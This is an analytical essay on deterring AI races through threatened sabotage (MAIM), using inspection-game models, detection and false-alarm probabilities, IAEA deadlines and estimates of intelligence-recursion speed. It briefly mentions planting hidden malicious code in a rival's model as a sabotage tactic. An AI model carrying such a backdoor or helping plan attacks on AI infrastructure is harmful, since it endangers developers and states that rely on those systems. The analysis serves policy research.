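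The running example suggests why patience can take the place of a binding promise. Suppose B can see each month whether A did what it promised, and that after one lapse B never trusts A again, so both return to the basic game. Skipping a check raises A's payoff by 1 that month and lowers it by about 1.31 in every later month. A would skip only if it valued a payoff next month at less than about 43 percent of the same payoff now, and most governments are more patient than that.

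However, Andreozzi's assumptions fit a contest between two states poorly. A rival government is a single opponent that plans ahead, so it could comply for years and save its violation for the month that matters most. His result also concerns the inspector's payoff, not the number of crimes. In his 2008 working paper of the same title, a forward-looking inspector may tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one, which a state that fears a single successful violation could not accept.

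Economists have a standard model of reputation for cases where the other side does reason carefully. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) describes a long-lived player who is either strategic or a "commitment type" that mechanically repeats the same action, and the other side assigns some probability to each. The classic commitment type is a firm that fights every new competitor with low prices, even though it would earn more in the short run by making room for them. A strategic player can benefit from the other side's doubt by imitating the commitment type, but *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) proves, for a class of such games, that even an extremely patient player can do no better through reputation than by committing outright.

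A reputation may also fall well short of that ceiling. According to *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019), the ideal commitment is clearly optimal if the follower is certain that the leader is committed and knows the leader's exact strategy. A record of past inspections doesn't give B either kind of knowledge. If A claims to inspect in 25 percent of months and B sees no inspection for a year, B can be fairly confident that the claim is false, because this would happen only about 3 percent of the time if the claim were true. Smaller shortfalls are much harder to detect. B would profit from violating if the true rate were 20 percent, but it would need about 300 months (25 years) of observation before the gap between 20 and 25 percent was twice the standard error.

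A can shorten this time by inspecting far more often than it needs to. If it inspected half the time, B could tell within a year or two that the rate was above 25 percent. Inspections would cost A 0.5 a month, twice as much as a verifiable 25 percent rate, but this is still low compared with the basic game.

### A treaty body and an intelligence service

An international inspectorate could meet nearly all of these requirements. A body like the joint secretariat that Daley imagines for a US–Chinese agreement could publish its inspection rate, hold the draw in front of both governments and open the records afterwards. It would also be less tempted to skip checks if the parties gave it a budget it could spend only on inspections.

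An intelligence service has little ability to announce an inspection rate and bind itself to it. If A tells B how often it reads the emails of B's engineers, B will look for the leak. The nearest match in the literature is *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002), which models "silent" inspections that the inspected party doesn't notice unless the inspector raises a false alarm. If B is complying, A's false alarms are therefore B's only evidence that A is watching. A could publish some of the violations it discovers, but it will have none to publish if its threat is working. B must then estimate A's diligence from A's incentives, as in the basic game, and some violations should be expected.

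A can still change those incentives. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, point out that an enforcer can commit by spending its resources before the offender acts, or by signing contracts with its employees. If A has already launched its satellites and hired its analysts, it saves almost nothing by skipping a check of B's data centre. If the cost of a check fell from 1 to 0.1 in the running example, B's violation rate would fall to about 0.16 percent without any promise from A. B may also be able to see some of this spending, through budgets or launches, even when it cannot see the checks.

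Leshem and Tabbach argue mainly that commitment isn't always the better policy. They consider offences that vary in size, such as oil spills, and compare an enforcer who promises to investigate every case equally hard with one who sees the size of the offence before deciding how hard to investigate. The flexible enforcer does better than the committed one when penalties are low enough, because a promise to investigate then deters few people. The flexible enforcer also does better than in a simultaneous game, because offenders keep their offences small to avoid attracting attention. They suggest that their model helps explain why violence rose in Mexico after President Felipe Calderón began a campaign against drug trafficking in late 2006, though one episode with many possible causes is weak support.

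Critics of MAIM argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged. If they are right, the effective penalty is low, and A may do better to watch B's build-up and adjust its scrutiny accordingly. This works only for the part of the build-up that A can see, such as the size and number of data centres. It gives B a reason to keep that part modest, but no reason to avoid a forbidden project that looks the same from outside.

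## How likely detection must be before a sabotage threat deters

In the examples so far, A automatically punished B whenever a check revealed a violation, and never punished B by mistake. A state that threatens sabotage can't rely on either. Its leaders may learn that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion and still decide not to attack. An attack may fail, and the report that prompted it may be wrong.

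### The condition as a formula

Let P be the probability that A detects a violation, responds to it and stops the project in time. Let E be the probability that A disables B's project by mistake when B has complied. B's payoffs are the same as in the basic game, except that a mistaken attack also lowers B's payoff by L.

A violation succeeds with probability 1 − P, so on average it brings B

(1 − P)G − PL.

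Complying brings −EL, because a complying B still runs the risk of a mistaken attack. B does at least as well by complying when

−EL ≥ (1 − P)G − PL, which rearranges to (P − E)L ≥ (1 − P)G.

This is the observability condition. The left side is the extra loss that B can expect if it violates, and the right side is what it can expect to gain by getting away with it. Solving for P gives the lowest probability that deters:

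P ≥ (G + EL) / (G + L).

If A makes no mistakes and every detected violation ends in successful sabotage, the condition reduces to that of the basic game, with P equal to pd. With G = 10 and L = 40, B complies when P is at least 0.2.

The condition depends on the difference between P and E. If A is as likely to disable a complying project as a forbidden one, the difference is zero and no loss is large enough to deter B, because B runs the same risk whether or not it complies.

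The closest published model is in Lippitz and Strait's *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), which studies short-notice visits to places where one side suspects the other of hiding weapons. The inspected state compares four outcomes: evasion that goes unpunished, evasion that brings a response, compliance that the inspector accepts, and compliance that brings a groundless response. The probability that the inspector responds to an evader is x, and the probability that it leaves a complying state alone is y. If both kinds of response cause the inspected state a loss of L, the paper's inequality for deterrence becomes the observability condition, with x as P and 1 − y as E. For G = 10 and L = 40, the inequality is x + 0.8y > 1.

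Lippitz and Strait wrote about missiles and thought real arms control was too uncertain for anyone to draw the boundary precisely. They also held the inspector's behaviour fixed, so the condition tests whether a promise to inspect and sabotage would deter if A kept it.

### What follows detection

Suppose A detects 90 percent of violations, responds to half of those it detects, and stops the project in 70 percent of the cases where it responds. Then

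P = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315.

Good monitoring cannot make up for a weak response. Even perfect monitoring would raise P only to 0.35, while responding to every detected violation would double it to 0.63. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps affect one another, as long as each probability is conditional on the step before it.

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the same point about treaties in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, he asked "after detection—what?" and wrote that a violator may expect to discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction.

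Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts why Iklé was pessimistic. Iklé thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that governments would have trouble maintaining the sanctions. The injured country might not want to endanger larger policies over an evasion that had already succeeded. He also had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly.

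Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state considering sabotage has to fear retaliation by the victim as well as sanctions. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. In reply to doubts about states' resolve, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence services and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on them. But a head of government must still decide whether to carry out a prepared attack.

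The choice of weapon affects both the chance that A responds and the chance that the response works. Suppose A would answer 80 percent of detected violations with a cyberattack that works 30 percent of the time, but only 20 percent with missiles that work 90 percent of the time. If A detects 90 percent of violations, P is about 0.22 for the cyberattack and 0.16 for the missiles. If A would also follow one in five failed cyberattacks with missiles, P would be about 0.31. This is an argument for the ladder of escalation in MAIM, though the figures are invented and the victim might use the time between attacks to protect itself.

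No one has measured these probabilities, but Oscar Delaney has published guesses in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He considers an American project that China might want to stop, and puts the chance that China expects the project to leave it nearly powerless at 70 percent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it mounts attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the two yields 42 percent, which roughly corresponds to P. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down, which brings the probability of the whole sequence to about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgements, and the 70 percent concerns China's beliefs about superintelligence more than its ability to see into a laboratory.

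### Whether an attack would stop the project

In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would mostly delay a project. Developers closely track a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware varies in make and is run by several operators, who could switch off the power before an attack spread. In the role-playing exercises he had seen about a race to superintelligence, which he calls a limited sample, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing at a slower pace.

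Physical attacks would do more damage. Strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, showing that commercial computing sites are vulnerable. But hitting some of a company's regional sites is much easier than stopping a great power's AI programme at home. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild or move its model training to other sites. Delaney notes, however, that computing power is still concentrated and that dispersing it would take time and money. He also suggests that an attacker could plant hidden malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave its owner afraid to use the model for military purposes.

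Whether a delay counts as success depends on the size of B's lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and the six-month delay that Delaney uses as his test would erase a lead of that size. If B were years ahead, the same delay would only postpone its gain. A therefore needs to know how far ahead B is before it can estimate an attack's probability of success.

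### How much sabotage costs a racer

Three sets of payoffs show how far the required P can move.

| Case | G | L | E | Lowest P that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Running example with mistaken attacks | 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| High gain, small loss | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |

The P of 0.315 from the earlier example would deter B in the running example but not in the other two cases. If A mistakenly attacks one in five complying projects, even the P of 0.35 that it could reach with perfect detection is slightly too low to deter B.

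The case with a high gain and a small loss matches the view of Iskander Rehman and colleagues, the RAND critics who hold that giving up an AI programme is about as bad for a state as having it attacked. Abecassis similarly argues that a state will not give up the race to avoid a delay if it expects permanent security or world dominance from superintelligence, and subjugation if a rival gets there first.

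Iklé had seen this problem in arms control. He distinguished restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than that. If the response is only restorative, a cheater can gain but cannot lose, which Iklé summed up from the cheater's side as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Sabotage that removes only the forbidden project is purely restorative, so L = 0 in the formula, and the condition then requires P = 1 for any gain, however small.

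Abecassis therefore thinks an effective threat would have to extend to targets outside the AI programme. This would raise L but may lower P, because the threat would be more dangerous to carry out and A would be less willing to respond. With G = 100 and P = 0.315, L must be at least 217 to deter B. If A also had a 20 percent chance of attacking B even if B complied, L would have to be almost 600.

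Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage and the threat of it hinder even a state that races regardless. Rivals would step up their interventions and repeatedly disrupt its project. Even if no attack came, the state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it ignored both demands for transparency and intermediate attacks, other states would have ample evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

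These costs can be added to the condition. Let K be what a violator pays for hardening and disruption whether or not A finally stops it. B then complies when

(P − E)L + K ≥ (1 − P)G.

With G = 100, L = 5 and E = 0, a K of 20 lowers the required P from 0.95 to 0.76, and a K of 50 lowers it to 0.48. For P = 0.315 to be enough, K, the cost of hardening and disruption, would have to be about 67, two-thirds of what B hopes to gain. Hendrycks and Khoja do not estimate this cost. Hardening also makes attacks less likely to succeed. If it halved A's chance of stopping the project, P would fall to about 0.16 and K would have to be about 84 to deter B.

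Repeated attempts help A more, provided that the project takes long enough. If A had an independent 31.5 percent chance of stopping B every month, P would be about 0.97 for a nine-month project, enough to deter even in the critics' case. But the monthly chances are unlikely to be independent. An intelligence service that overlooked a hidden site in March will probably overlook it in April, and a government too afraid of war to respond in March may well feel the same later.

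Hendrycks and Khoja's further answer is to tie sabotage to especially risky paths, such as an intelligence recursion, so that states choose less risky ones. B then gives up less by complying. Suppose B's ordinary AI programme is worth 50 to it and superintelligence 150. If the rule forbids only a recursion, B keeps the 50 by complying. It gains a further 100 by violating successfully, and loses 50 if A's attack destroys both programmes. The required P is 100/150, or about 0.67. If the rule forbids all advanced AI, B is left with nothing whether it complies or is attacked, which is the situation Rehman and colleagues describe. Then G is 150, L is 0 and only certain detection and defeat would deter B.

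Their objection is therefore weaker against a narrow rule than a broad one, but a narrow rule is harder to monitor. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line earlier, for example at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power, because A could see B cross it. B would also have to give up more to comply, so an earlier line raises both the P that A can achieve and the P that A needs.

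The formula assumes that B cares only about the average result. Abecassis acknowledges that governments are often more cautious, and that the likely loss of an enormous investment might deter one even when the gamble is favourable on average. He also notes that fear can have the opposite effect, since a state that expects ruin if it holds back may accept odds it would otherwise refuse.

### Whose estimates count

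The G and L in the condition are B's estimates, not A's, and B also acts on its beliefs about P and E. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller stresses the gap between strategic reality and what leaders believe about it. A secret capability to sabotage B's data centres does not help deter B if B doesn't suspect it exists.

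Estimates of G differ widely. Hendrycks and Khoja think that sole access to superintelligence would probably bring dominance. Mazarr expects capabilities to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers absolute dominance. The danger of losing control reduces G. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to B if it stays under control, but B sees a 20 percent chance of a disaster worth −200. B's expected gain is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, and with L = 40 the required P falls from 0.71 to 0.5. A could therefore make its threat more effective by persuading B that a recursion is dangerous, even without better satellites or weapons.

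B in turn needs to know A's payoffs, because they determine whether A will respond. Suppose B's success would harm A by 100, a successful attack would prevent 80 of that harm, and attacks succeed 70 percent of the time. Attacking a forbidden project would then prevent 56 of harm on average. If retaliation and other consequences would harm A by 40, A should attack only when it is at least 71 percent sure that B's project is forbidden, since 0.71 × 56 is about 40. If A fears B's project so much that it expects ten times the harm, an attack would prevent 560 on average, and A should attack when it is only 7 percent sure.

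The same beliefs affect both B's incentive to cheat and A's willingness to respond. If A and B both accept Mazarr's view, B has less reason to cheat, but A also has less reason to respond, so its threat is less credible. If both accept the view of Hendrycks and Khoja, A's threat is credible, but A may attack on slight evidence.

### Why an alarm may be probably false

A mistaken attack becomes more likely when violations are rare. To work out how likely an alarm is to be right, A must know how common violations are, as well as the detection probability d and the false-alarm rate (the probability of an alarm when B has complied).

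Suppose A believes that 5 percent of projects like B's are forbidden ones. Its intelligence service raises an alarm over 90 percent of these and, by mistake, over 5 percent of the others. Of 2,000 such projects, 100 are forbidden and 90 of them set off an alarm. The other 1,900 set off 95 false alarms. Only 90 of the 185 alarms, or about 49 percent, are right. This is the rule of probability named after Thomas Bayes:

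probability that an alarm is right = 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49.

In the example where retaliation cost A 40, A would not attack on an alarm of this quality. A's chance of responding would be 0 instead of 0.5, so B could ignore the threat even though A detects nine in ten violations.

Successful deterrence makes alarms less reliable. If B violated only 1.6 percent of the time, as in the basic game, about 22 percent of alarms would be correct. If B always complied, every alarm would be false, and every attack A launched in response would be a mistake. A would need some other reason for suspicion, such as an informant's report, before it could put much trust in an alarm.

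False alarms also add up. Suppose A checks monthly with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, responds to half its alarms, and disables its target in 70 percent of attacks. A complying B then has a 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 percent chance of being successfully sabotaged each month, or about 19 percent over a year. The observability condition requires A to count P over the same period as E, but a government that has complied all year may not be reassured by that comparison.

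Doubtful evidence has done lasting damage in earlier disputes. Roberts recounts that in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and that many allies concluded they could not trust Washington with evidence. After the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, it failed to persuade critics that the plant had made weapons. Roberts adds that other governments may find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment. Sabotage requires less support from allies than sanctions do, but B also knows this history, and an attack on one country based on doubtful evidence may raise every other country's estimate of E.

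### Stricter alarms and second looks

A can demand stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, which leads to fewer mistaken attacks but more missed violations. Lippitz and Strait write that an inspector who responds to minimal evidence makes many false accusations, while one who waits too long lets violations go unpunished. Neither extreme is likely to enforce compliance.

To put numbers on the trade-off, suppose that A's analysts combine all their evidence into one score, and A raises an alarm whenever a score passes a cut-off. The scores of complying projects follow a bell curve, and those of forbidden projects follow an equally wide curve centred on a higher value. The distance between the curves determines which pairs of error rates A can have. The table uses the distance at which A can detect 90 percent of forbidden projects with false alarms on 5 percent of complying ones. As before,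 5 percent of projects are forbidden, A responds to half its alarms, 70 percent of its attacks succeed, and the payoffs are those of the running example. The last column is B's payoff from complying minus its payoff from violating, so a negative number means that B violates.

| False-alarm rate | Violations detected | Alarms that are right | B's advantage from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 21% | 4.4 |
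| 5% | 90% | 49% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 73% | 79% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 96% | −2.4 |

Of these rules, the one with 5 percent false alarms gives B the strongest reason to comply, but about half the attacks under it would hit innocent projects. The rule with 0.1 percent false alarms would let A attack with little risk of hitting an innocent project, but it would not deter B. Loosening the rule beyond 5 percent hardly improves detection, and the additional mistaken attacks reduce B's reward for complying.

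The comparison changes if stronger evidence makes A more willing to act. If A responded to 90 percent of its alarms under the strictest rule, P would rise from 0.15 to 0.27 and B would comply. A leader who insists on near-certainty can therefore still deter a rival who believes that near-certainty will lead to an attack. Mazarr expects leaders to err in the opposite direction. He and his RAND colleagues feared that each side would study the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because neither could know when the moment of danger had come.

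A second, independent source of evidence works better than a stricter cut-off. Suppose that after each alarm A checks again by a different method, also with 90 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, and attacks only if both agree. A then catches 81 percent of violations and mistakenly attacks only 0.25 percent of complying projects, so about 94 percent of its attacks hit violators. B's advantage from complying is about 4.1. With one test, a false-alarm rate that low would require a cut-off so strict that A detected only about 55 percent of violations. The improvement depends on the two methods making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same informant.

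Lippitz and Strait expected suspect-site inspections to serve as such a second look. Satellites and intercepted signals would usually reveal only something related to a forbidden weapon, which would justify a request to visit but not an accusation. A visit could then clear a state that had complied. They also saw that if the inspector insists on confirmation, a violator can refuse entry, move the weapons or conceal them, and the inspector's original evidence loses its force. If B could hide a forbidden project from the second look half the time, A would catch only 45 percent of violations. P would fall to about 0.16, and B would again do better to violate. For the second look to help, A must treat a refused or delayed visit as evidence of guilt, even though a state may also refuse to protect ordinary secrets.

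## Detecting a violation in time

The observability condition counts only violations that A stops in time, but the calculations so far have mostly left out timing. An inspector who can make only a few visits must choose when to make them, and a visit after B has finished its project is useless to A.

### A few visits spread over a year

The simplest case is Dresher's game of limited visits. Suppose A may visit B's data centre in three of the next twelve months, B sees each visit, and B plans one violation during the year. If A uses its visits in January, February and March, B can safely violate in April. If A always saves them for the last three months, B can safely violate in January. A therefore has to decide at random each month whether to visit, with odds that depend on how many visits and months remain.

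One can solve the game by working backwards from the last month. Let W(n, m) be what B expects when n months and m visits remain, as a share of the gain from a successful violation. A success counts as 1 and getting caught as −b, where b is the penalty divided by the gain. If A has no visits left, W = 1, because B can violate safely. If A has a visit for every remaining month, W = 0, because B does best to comply. In between, A sets the inspection rate p for the current month so that B is indifferent between violating at once and waiting:

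(1 − p) − pb = pW(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p)W(n − 1, m).

The left side is B's expected result from violating now. The right side is its expected result from waiting a month, by which time A may have used up a visit. Von Stengel proves that for any number of months and visits the solution is

W(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n, and

s(n, m) = b<sup>m</sup> + C(n, 1)b<sup>m−1</sup> + C(n, 2)b<sup>m−2</sup> + … + C(n, m).

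The inspection rate for the current month is s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m).

With twelve months, three visits and a penalty equal to the gain (b = 1), C(11, 3) is 165 and s(12, 3) is 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299. B's expected payoff is then 165/299, or about 0.55 of the gain from a successful violation, and A visits in the first month with probability 67/299, or about 22 percent. The table shows how both numbers change with the penalty.

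| Penalty divided by gain (b) | Chance of a visit in the first month | B's expected gain, as a share of a successful violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.30 |
| 9 | 9% | 0.07 |

Von Stengel assumes that a visit always reveals a violation. In the running example, a visit reveals one 80 percent of the time, and a violator loses an average of 30 in a month with a visit. That is three times the gain of 10, so the row for b = 3 applies.

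The last column also gives the probability that A uses up its visits before the last month. This is because B can always comply until A runs out of visits and then violate safely, and against A's best strategy B can do no better. The 0.55, for example, is the probability that A has used up its three visits before the last month. A holds visits in reserve to keep this probability low. A heavy penalty makes this easier, because even a 9 percent chance of a visit is then enough to make B wait. With b = 9, A still has a visit available for the last month 93 percent of the time. If A had only one visit for the year, it would use it in each of the first eleven months with a probability of about 5 percent, and save it for the last month 48 percent of the time.

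Keeping inspections in reserve is useful only if it deters the other side. Ferguson and Melolidakis give an example where it doesn't. A polluter has twenty truckloads of toxic waste and twenty days to dump them in a river, and an inspector can watch on only one of those days. Getting caught with a truckload costs twice as much as disposing of it legally. The inspector's best strategy is to use its only visit on the first day with probability one half. One visit cannot stop a polluter who dumps almost every day, and an early visit is as likely to catch a truckload as a late one.

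B's ability to count the visits also hurts A considerably. If A drew lots each month with a 26 percent chance of a visit, it would make about three visits a year on average, and B would comply throughout. If A made exactly three visits a year, B's expected payoff would be 0.30 of the value of a successful violation. This supports von Stengel's suggestion that a treaty should fix the frequency of inspections and not their number.

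A usually does not know whether B has already violated in a month without a visit. Von Stengel proves that A doesn't need to know, because A's best schedule is the same however many violations B intends or has completed. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward for it, and sabotage fits that requirement badly. B loses about as much from the bombing of a data centre whether the attack interrupts an early step of a project or the last and most valuable one. A would therefore want to guard the last step more closely, which requires knowing how far B has got.

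### Several places to watch

A must also divide its inspections among places. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) models this as a game with many players, in which an inspectorate divides its resources among the states under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to try to deter all of them.

The formula for the inspection rate from the basic game, p = G / (d(G + L)), shows why A may be unable to deter two rivals with one inspection team. Suppose the team can check one rival a month. Rival X has the payoffs of the running example, so A must check it 25 percent of the time. Rival Y expects to gain ten times as much from a violation, so A must check it 89 percent of the time. Together they need 114 percent of the team's time, so A cannot deter both. An equal split would check X more often than necessary and leave Y violating every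 month. If better technology raised the detection probability, d, from 0.8 to 0.95, the two rates would fall to 21 and 75 percent, and one team would be enough.

An inspectorate that followed this rule would check each state according to how tempted it believed that state to be, and governments would take offence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under the treaty, avoids such guesses. It plans its work for each state from six objective factors, such as the state's nuclear fuel cycle and the type of agreement in force. It also analyses how a state could obtain material for a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to do so. An intelligence service can act on its suspicions, but it will then check a rival too rarely if it wrongly believes that the rival has little temptation to cheat.

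### Deadlines and growing losses

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes two ways inspection theorists have modeled late detection. In some models, the inspector's loss grows with the time between the start of a violation and its detection. In others, a detection counts only if it comes before a deadline.

*Imperfect inspection games over time* models a factory that pollutes a river. The inspector may make one unannounced inspection during the year, and a perfect inspection at the end of the year reveals any violation. If the unannounced inspection is also perfect, the inspector should make it at a random moment in the first 63 percent of the year, because a later one would save too little time over the final inspection. The pollution then lasts 37 percent of a year on average, or about 4.4 months. If the unannounced inspection misses 20 percent of violations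 and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, the average rises to about 5.4 months. A false alarm hurts the inspector because the factory then knows that the only surprise inspection is over.

Even late detection of river pollution is useful, because it can prevent further harm. For a threat to sabotage an AI project, a deadline is more realistic, because late sabotage may be useless. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) analyses a game with such a deadline, which is set by the aims of the agreement. The inspector makes a fixed number of inspections in a set period, and the inspectee violates at most once. Inspections can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and a false alarm harms both sides. The paper derives conditions under which the inspections deter violations, both when the inspectee can exploit what it learns during the period and when it cannot.

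Suppose that every inspection detects any violation under way, and that A inspects at the end of each quarter. If the critical time is three months, A catches every violation in time, even if B knows the dates. If the critical time is one month, B can start the day after an inspection and finish long before the next. A would then do better to choose the four months in which it inspects each year at random. If B could not see the inspections, it would face a one in three chance of detection in any month, which is enough to deter it in the running example.

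### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

Nuclear safeguards show what a working deadline requires. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), or low-enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

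The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, which a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Their pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium or thorium | 3–12 months |

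These estimates are deliberately cautious. They assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process with substitute materials and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and put the weapon together. The IAEA uses them to decide how soon it must be able to detect a loss, and so how often to inspect.

The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component, because a state could take nuclear material in two ways. It might remove a whole significant quantity at once, which calls for frequent checks during the year. Or it might take small amounts over many months, which inspectors can discover by adding up the facility's accounts over a longer period. Similarly, a state with a large data centre could use the whole building for a forbidden project, or divert a small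 share of the chips for a long time.

The accounts never balance perfectly because every measurement has some error, so inspectors must judge whether a shortfall is larger than error would explain. Suppose they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the typical error in a plutonium account is 2 kilograms, they would detect the loss of 8 kilograms about 99 percent of the time. If the typical error is 8 kilograms, as it might be at a plant that handles a great deal of material, they would detect it only about 26 percent of the time. The IAEA warns that a state could hide a diversion within the measurement error where measurements are poor or the quantities very large.

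The IAEA sets targets for each state in an internal plan and has no single detection probability that all its inspections must reach. It expects better detection to deter more, but calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". It bases its deadlines on metallurgy, not on estimates of what a state would gain or lose.

This works because the properties of plutonium don't change. A rule against intelligence recursion would need an equivalent of the significant quantity, such as the computing capacity that could support recursion, and an equivalent of the conversion time. That threshold would probably keep falling, because developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. Unlike a hostile intelligence service, the IAEA can also get a state's permission to install instruments that send readings to its headquarters, so it doesn't have to rely on visits alone where its deadlines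 are short.

### What a short deadline demands

Suppose A checks B's leading data centres at random moments, once a month on average, and each check has a 0.8 chance of detecting a recursion under way. While a recursion lasted, A would detect it 0.8 times a month on average, so the probability of detecting it within t months is 1 − e<sup>−0.8t</sup>. The table also gives the result for weekly checks.

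| Critical time | Detected in time, monthly checks | Detected in time, weekly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 17% | 55% |
| 2 weeks | 31% | 80% |
| 1 month | 55% | 97% |
| 3 months | 91% | more than 99.9% |
| 6 months | 99% | more than 99.9% |

In the running example, B complies if A stops at least 20 percent of violations. Monthly checks easily achieve this when the critical time is six months. When it is a week, they fall short even if A responds to every detection and every attack succeeds. If A responds to only half of its detections and 70 percent of its attacks succeed, it must detect 57 percent of violations in time. Monthly checks then suffice only if the critical time is longer than a month.

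The critical time is also shorter than the project, because A needs time to confirm an alarm, decide and attack. If B needs three weeks to complete a recursion and A needs two weeks to act, A has one week to detect it.

A can check more often, but this increases the number of false alarms. In the earlier example with a high gain and a small loss, A had to stop 95 percent of violations. To detect that many within a week, A would have to check about 16 times a month, or roughly every other day. Suppose A accepts a 20 percent chance of sabotaging an innocent project within a year, and again responds to half its alarms and succeeds in 70 percent of its attacks. A could then tolerate a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent per check with monthly checks, but only about 0.3 percent with 16 checks a month. Under the bell curves of the earlier example, A would detect only about 58 percent of violations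 per check with a cut-off that strict, so it would need still more checks.

These figures assume that the errors in each check are independent. Two inspections of the same building in the same week will often repeat the same error. Frequent checks then produce fewer extra false alarms, but also fewer extra detections, than the calculation suggests. A new violation may also leave less evidence than one that has gone on for months.

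### How long a recursion would take

Hendrycks and Khoja, summarizing Abecassis, say that a recursion could take days to weeks. Abecassis's own essay for MIRI is more cautious and gives no figure. He writes that others find it plausible that a recursion would happen too quickly for anyone to identify and respond to it. He argues that a state that waits until automated researchers are at work has left itself almost no margin for error, whichever estimate is right. He compares the problem to nuclear "breakout", the rapid move from permitted activity to a weapon, and thinks the equivalent distance for AI is extremely short.

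Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections of months to years, but they also warn that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after it begins research at machine speed. These claims are hard to reconcile. A faster recursion gives rivals more reason to fear it but less chance of stopping it.

Evidence published in 2026 supports parts of both views. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress through better software alone. The outcome depends largely on r, the returns to research effort. Better AI systems amount to more and faster researchers, but new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the added research effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if r is below 1.

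Estimates from past AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. If it stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

In the simplest model of this kind, each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the one before, so the next would take about eight weeks. Abecassis's critics and allies could therefore both be right, about different stages. A would have more than a year to respond if it noticed full automation when it began, but only weeks if it noticed after the first tenfold rise. Taken literally, the model predicts infinitely fast progress soon afterwards, so some bottleneck would have to slow progress, and the dispute is partly about when that would happen.

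Training time is the clearest candidate for a brake on recursive improvement, since a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If every new generation needed a run of that length, a recursion could not finish in weeks, and monthly checks would have a 91 percent chance of catching it during a single run. But a developer can also improve one model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far this could go. Experiments could be another brake. Nobody knows yet whether the computing capacity they need grows in proportion to the size of training runs, but if it does, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

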